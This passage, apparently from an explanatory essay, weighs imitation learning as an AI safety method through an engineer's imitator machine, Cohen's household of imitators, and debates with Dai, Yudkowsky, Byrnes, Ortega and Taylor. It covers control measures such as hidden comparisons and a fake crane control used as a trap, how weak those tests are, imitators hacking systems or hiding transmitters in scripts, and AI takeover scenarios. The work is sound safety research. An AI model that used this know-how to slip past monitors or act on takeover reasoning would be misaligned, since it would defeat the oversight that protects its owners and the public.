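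2. The range is one eight-hour day of requests from existing clients and colleagues about steel brackets, pump mountings and control scripts. A filter in front of the machine sends everything else to her. Urgent questions from crane operators go to her as well, so the owners can leave timing out of the comparison. So do questions about whether a machine is answering, because a perfect imitator of her would answer them falsely.

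3. The only output channel is text on the terminal. The machine can't reach the crane or her private mail. A notice that the machine can't alter tells people what is answering them. A control script goes on acting after the machine has shut down, so she reads every script before anyone runs it.

4. The training record is the ten years of replies she sent before the firm had such a machine. The only score is the logarithmic one, and nobody rewards the machine for pleasing clients. If it starts from an existing language model, that model should have learned only to predict text, preferably text that people wrote.

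5. The machine follows Cohen and colleagues' rule, so it is more likely to ask her when its leading models of her disagree. If the chance of asking is above 1 per cent, it hands her the whole request.

6. One copy runs at a time, at roughly her speed. It starts each morning from the same saved state and reads the log of open requests.

7. The owners accept the effects she would have had herself, including the one cracked weld in ten that she misses. They also accept the electricity the machine uses, the clients who behave differently because of the notice, and whatever she does with her free time. They don't accept any signal that leaves by another route.

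8. A random device sends one request in a hundred to her and hides the machine's forecast. The owners stop the machine if its score on these requests falls well below its score on old replies that they kept out of training. They also stop it if its odds change when they alter something that wouldn't affect her, or if it uses a fake crane control that they have left within reach. A reply that she insists she would never send stops the machine until someone can explain it.

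The fifth step makes any reply at most 1.01 times as likely as it would be from her. Over a day of 100 replies, no event becomes more than $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7, times as likely. This holds only if the true model of her stays among the leading ones and people write to the machine as they would to her. The notice makes the second condition less likely to hold, so the owners have to choose between relying on it and being honest with their clients.

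The tests in the last step are weak. At 100 requests a day, the firm gets one hidden comparison a day, or 250 in a working year. If none of them reveals a reply she would never send, the owners can be 95 per cent confident only that such replies make up less than 1.2 per cent of the total. A falling score may also just mean that she has changed her mind since 1 March. So most of the protection has to come from the narrow range, the single channel and the rule for asking. Nobody has shown how to apply that rule to large neural networks and keep its guarantee. The firm could train several dozen networks separately and treat them as the leading models, but they might all be wrong about her in the same way.

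At best, the firm gains one more engineer, minus the time she spends on requests that come back to her. If 15 of every 100 requests come back, the machine frees about 85 per cent of her day. A new colleague would cost more but would know about different welds. To gain much more, the owners would have to run more copies, speed them up or widen their range, and each change would put the machine in situations that her record doesn't cover.

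### A household of imitators

Cohen once proposed making all of those changes. In a LessWrong post written before his papers on imitation, he imagined a group of people living in a house with a computer. The builders would show the group pictures, videos and audio files, and record what the group typed in response. The people would take turns so that nobody worked while tired. A learner would find the most probable model of the household. Once the builders were satisfied with the model, they would freeze it and run many copies at much faster than human speed.

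He wanted to know whether enough of these copies could prevent anyone from building a dangerous AI. He suggested they could monitor computers, write code, make money and manage one another. They might also hack into systems, or pose as a publisher to trick someone into running hidden code.

In the discussion that followed, he described a version that never stops learning. Before each action, it estimates how much it would learn from seeing what the people do. If the estimate is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, the people choose the action. Otherwise the machine acts alone, and

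$$\mathrm{KL}(H\,\|\,M) < \frac{\varepsilon}{w},$$

where $w$ is the weight the machine currently gives to the true model of the household. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001 nats and $w$ is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.1 nats. This divergence puts the people first, so it still allows a chance of up to 9.5 per cent that the machine does something they would never do. The rule for asking in his later work is safer for that reason.

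Wei Dai questioned the proposal. He argued that a machine that runs much faster than people will take many actions between one human answer and the next, so the person it calls on won't have seen most of what it has done. An accurate imitation therefore imitates someone who has amnesia between steps but can read old notes. Cohen agreed, and added that one step could produce a large piece of a program. Dai still expected a programmer with this amnesia to do worse than an ordinary one.

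Dai also asked whether copies in charge of other copies might want to take over the world. Cohen thought this worry minor compared with the usual ones about AI, as long as the people copied were well adjusted. He also thought the system would be easy to control, because its owners could watch everything, edit memories and make the copies happy at almost no cost. He called this "a dictator's dream". That much control is a good reason to worry about who the owners are and, if the copies have interests of their own, about the copies too.

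### Whether imitation would arrive too late

Cohen's plan works only if the imitators exist before the dangerous AI they are meant to prevent. Yudkowsky argued that exact imitation would probably come later, because imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It is easier to build a Go program that beats Shusaku, a nineteenth-century master, than one that plays so much like him that a scholar can't tell the difference. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper. An AI that imitated a person exactly would need all of that person's abilities on top of its own.

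He concluded from this that developers would be able to build some dangerous AI before they could build an exact imitator, and that the wait in between could be fatal. He also concluded that the system that learned to imitate would itself be a very powerful AI, and that its builders couldn't use imitation to make it safe, because they wouldn't have an imitator until it worked. Settling for a rougher copy would weaken the guarantee that made imitation attractive. He thought that even copying someone with an IQ of 90 for one day would take an AI able to think about whole systems as complicated as a person.

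Christiano "totally" agreed that exact imitation requires more than superior ability, and said this was why nobody should rely on it. He didn't think this made his wider approach fail, because that approach relied on his two other safeguards, informed oversight and reliability.

In a more detailed argument with Cohen about the timing, Dai pointed out that an AI pursuing a goal needs to model people only as accurately as its goal requires. An imitator also has to capture their odd habits and stray memories, because nobody knows in advance which details it can safely leave out. Dai also noted that AI systems reached human level in multiplayer video games before anyone could imitate the human players.

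Cohen replied that an imitator only has to model people in the situations they meet, while a planner must also work out how they would react to plans it may never carry out. Suppose an AI needs $h$ steps of experience to predict people well, and $h + d$ steps to take over the world. Cohen expected $d$ to be much smaller than $h$, because outwitting people is the hard part of taking over and depends on predicting them. In that case, imitators and dangerous planners would become possible at about the same time, and a careful team with a modest lead could build an imitator first. Dai answered that an AI might find a way to kill everyone without understanding human strategy very well, and that it would need to know little about human values except that people would oppose it.

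Experience so far supports Yudkowsky and Dai about the order. Language models can solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, but digital twins are still poor copies of particular people. The objection matters much less for the engineer's machine, because matching her on requests about steel brackets should take far less ability than matching her on everything. But a machine with such a narrow range couldn't protect the world from any threat.

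### Whether an imitator can go on learning

The engineer gets better at her job over the years. In *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a machine trained only to imitate her couldn't do the same. He gives the example of a program that learns to play the video game Breakout over a million rounds, changing its weights as it goes. A second network learns to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and its builders then freeze its weights. To keep improving as the first program did, the second network would have to reproduce a huge series of weight changes using only its temporary activity.

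Byrnes accepts that an ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could manage this, because it would consider every possible algorithm, including the one the first program uses. A real network has far fewer algorithms to choose from. It could imitate the engineer as she is today, or as she would be after a month of studying a subject already in its training data. But Byrnes doesn't think it could imitate her spending years developing a new field.

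Byrnes imagines training a language model on text without any trace of linear algebra, then giving it several textbooks on the subject to read. He predicts that it won't be able to answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Each time the model produces a word, it has to make sense of the books from scratch in a fixed number of layers, and nobody can understand eigenvectors before matrix multiplication. A student would need weeks to learn the subject, but her brain would change as she read. Notes wouldn't solve the problem, because a student who received notes from her future self would still have to spend those weeks learning what they meant.

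Yudkowsky had put a similar challenge to Christiano, who hoped that many imitations of people, each lasting a day, could together do what none could do alone. Yudkowsky imagined people who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening. He asked how they could invent a technique that depends on calculus, except by following rules that none of them understood. Christiano thought people working in short shifts would eventually reach good enough answers, and proposed testing this on simpler tasks.

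Several people disagreed with Byrnes in the comments on his post. One commenter argued that a model can write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that later passes can process the idea quickly, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write them well. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require learning as deep as inventing linear algebra. Byrnes replied that the model's notes are just more pages of the textbook.

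Another commenter blamed the transformer, the design behind most language models, rather than imitation. A transformer's number of layers limits how many learning steps it can carry out in one pass, however much text it reads. A network with a suitable lasting memory might not have this limit. A third commenter pointed to a method, published by the company Sakana in February 2026, that turns a document directly into a small change to a model's weights. Byrnes didn't count this as the kind of learning he meant.

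The experiments that seem to contradict Byrnes are hard to interpret. In one, a network trained on another program's learning history improved faster than that program had. Byrnes compared this to someone who watches a friend take twenty tries to beat an opponent in a video game, then does it in two. The viewer has learned how to beat that opponent, but not necessarily how to learn. The commenter who had cited the experiment conceded that Byrnes was probably right about that result, though not necessarily about the others.

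The dispute began in the comments on Wyeth's essay on uploading, which relies on Cohen and Hutter's claim that imitation is probably safe. Byrnes objected that the claim doesn't cover a machine that goes on learning by some other method. For example, a Pac-Man player that copies people who are kind to the ghosts will soon stop being kind if it then learns from its score.

Wyeth replied that he wanted a machine trained only by imitation, but good enough to imitate the way people learn. Byrnes suggested a test in which developers train AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing itself, to grandmaster level and stop there. An imitator studies AlphaZero's whole training history, then tries to continue to a far superhuman level with its own weights frozen. Wyeth at first said the imitator certainly could not do this. When he realized that Byrnes was asking about future imitators, he said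 it would work if the imitator could also play about as many games as AlphaZero.

Byrnes and Wyeth eventually agreed on part of the answer. If developers could write down a family of learning methods that included the human one, imitation could in principle find the method that matched a particular person. The machine's weights would then keep changing as it worked, in the way it had learned from that person. Byrnes set aside whether anyone could write down such a family, having said earlier that a machine that learns like a human would require reverse-engineering the brain. Wyeth saw no basic obstacle. Their real disagreement seems to be about whether this can be done, and the answer depends on learning methods that don't exist yet.

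Byrnes then asked why Wyeth needed anything more elaborate than a million copies of one person running at 100 times normal speed. Wyeth answered that nobody has lived for a thousand years, so it isn't clear what imitating someone for that long would mean. He also wanted a way to go beyond human ability.

The engineer's machine can avoid the problem because she is still learning. Each year, the firm can choose a new date and retrain the machine on what she has written unaided since the last one. The machine would be up to a year behind her, but it would never need to learn the way she does.

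### General intelligence as imitation

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) treats imitation as a possible foundation for all purposeful behaviour. Ortega's agent looks for short programs that could have produced everything it has seen, including what people do and what happens afterwards. It then acts by picking one of these programs at random, in proportion to its weight, and doing what that program would do next. Most theories instead describe an agent as maximizing a reward.

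Each program $p$ starts with a weight $w(p)$, which is larger for shorter programs. After $t$ steps, its weight is proportional to

$$w(p)\prod_{k=1}^{t} \nu_p(o_k \mid h_{k-1}, a_k),$$

where $a_k$ is the agent's action, $o_k$ is the world's response, $h_{k-1}$ is everything before them, and $\nu_p$ is the probability that the program gave to that response. The product leaves out the probability of the agent's own actions, because the agent's choices aren't evidence about the world.

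Suppose the engineer's machine starts with a 50 per cent probability that she is lenient and approves 90 per cent of brackets, and a 50 per cent probability that she is strict and approves 30 per cent. If the machine approves three brackets and counts its own approvals as evidence about her, its probability that she is lenient rises to 96 per cent. It will then approve more brackets, even though it has no new evidence from her.

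Ortega's agent has to learn what to do from answers that someone else gives. At each turn, a hidden coin decides whether the agent sees the right answer or has to supply its own. The agent can't tell which it will be, so whatever it learns from the answers it sees also applies to those it has to give. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence between the right answer's probabilities and the agent's on its $t$-th turn, with the right answer's first. If the odds that the agent must answer are never more than $r$ to 1, Ortega proves that

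$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t] \le r \ln\frac{1}{w},$$

where $w$ is the starting weight of the true program. The total is finite even if the agent runs forever, so it can make only a limited number of large mistakes.

That number could still be very high. Suppose the true program takes a million bits to describe and the agent has to answer one turn in ten. Then $r$ is $1/9$, and the limit is about 77,000 nats. The divergence on any turn is at least the probability that the agent does something the person never would. The theorem therefore allows an average of up to 77,000 such actions over the agent's lifetime, and one could be enough to bring down a crane.

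The agent is also idealized, since it has to consider infinitely many programs. Byrnes already accepts that an ideal imitator could learn how to learn, so the theorem doesn't settle his dispute with Wyeth. Ortega also shows that people could teach the agent any behaviour a computer can carry out, including maximizing a reward, so the agent would be no safer than the behaviour it sees.

### Other ways to limit impact

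An impact penalty doesn't require a trusted person to copy, and an AI under one can do its task better than any human. But the penalties proposed so far can discourage useful work or miss delayed effects. For the engineer's machine, a penalty makes more sense as an extra check on electricity and stray signals than as a replacement for imitation.

Jessica Taylor proposed a compromise called a quantilizer. It ranks the actions a person might take by how well they would do the task, and keeps the best ones, up to a combined probability of $q$ that the person would take them. It then picks one of these at random, in proportion to how likely the person is to take it. If $q$ is 1 per cent, the machine acts as the person would in the best 1 per cent of her attempts, according to the ranking.

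Keeping only a fraction $q$ of the probability makes any remaining action at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $c(a)$ is the harm from action $a$, which can't be negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[c(a)] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{H}[c(a)],$$

where $Q$ is the quantilizer and $H$ is the person. With $q$ at 1 per cent, the expected harm is at most 100 times what it would be with her.

In the earlier example, reinforcement learning raised the chance of a script that only passes its test from one in a million to about 2 per cent. A quantilizer with $q$ at 1 per cent would raise it to at most one in 10,000, which is 200 times lower. A quantilizer is therefore a much safer way than reinforcement learning to get work that is better than the engineer's usual work.

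But the limit applies to each choice separately. If the machine quantilizes three choices in a row, a sequence can become $100^3$, or a million, times as likely. The owners could avoid this by ranking whole days of work instead, but they would get only one of her better days. Quantilizing also magnifies the imitator's errors. If an imperfect copy hides a transmitter in one script out of 10,000, and those scripts rank highly, one in 100 of the quantilizer's scripts could contain a transmitter.

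The machine could also learn from people which changes matter. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about this on Arbital. Christiano imagined an agent that avoids changing something if it predicts that a person would call the change a problem. He thought this would work at least as well as first teaching the agent a measure of impact. Suppose the agent can't learn the complicated idea of an important change but can still learn the simpler idea of a big one. If 1 per cent of big changes are important, it can treat every big change as having a 1 per cent chance of being important, and act cautiously. Christiano also thought that learning had a better track record than writing rules by hand, and that low impact probably had no neat definition.

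Yudkowsky worried that people could not check enough changes. Ten checkers who each do four detailed checks and forty quick ones can look at 440 changes a day. If the AI ranks a catastrophic change 1,000th on its list of doubtful ones, nobody will look at it. He expected that any procedure sensitive enough to catch the disasters would also produce a huge number of false alarms.

He also wanted the builders to understand which idea of low impact the AI had learned. An AI trained on examples might learn a strange version that stopped working once the AI could make more elaborate plans, just as the right pattern of static can fool an image classifier. If low impact has a simple core, understanding it would give the builders more reason to trust the AI in new situations.

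In a related exchange, Christiano said that experiments should show which parts of the problem are hard to learn. Yudkowsky doubted that the decisive experiment would come in time. He argued that a simple system might do well because its tests resembled its training, which would be weak evidence about a far more capable system. He did not object to trying both approaches at once.

An imitator of the engineer learns about impact in much the way Christiano wanted. She avoids changes that she thinks matter, so her copy avoids them too, and nobody has to define them. But her record shows only how she uses the powers she has had, so Yudkowsky's worry about new and cleverer plans still applies if the owners give the machine new ones. His point about checkers also applies to the rule for asking. If too many requests come back to her, she will start to skim them.

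### Where imitation fits

Imitation suits work that a trusted person already does well, that leaves a long record, and that she can finish in a day. Checking routine brackets is a good example, especially if she can correct a mistake before the workshop cuts any steel. Imitation might also speed up supervision. If an inspector can recognize another AI's dangerous actions in time to stop them, an imitation of the inspector could watch many more actions. Cohen agreed that this would be sensible, though he doubted that developers would ever be in that situation.

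Imitation doesn't help when the person's own work isn't good enough. If the firm needs to catch 99 cracked welds in 100 and the engineer catches 90, it should buy a better inspection tool, because an accurate copy of her will also catch only 90. Imitation also can't produce a skill that nobody has. If no human had ever played Go, there would be no games to copy, but a program could still master it by playing against itself.

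Research is harder to judge. Some people have suggested asking a language model to write what a good researcher will publish decades from now. The model would have to go far enough beyond existing work to produce new ideas, but if it went too far, it might predict what a future AI would write under the researcher's name. Nobody knows how wide the range between those limits is. Asking for next month's work is safer but less useful, because the researcher will soon write it anyway.
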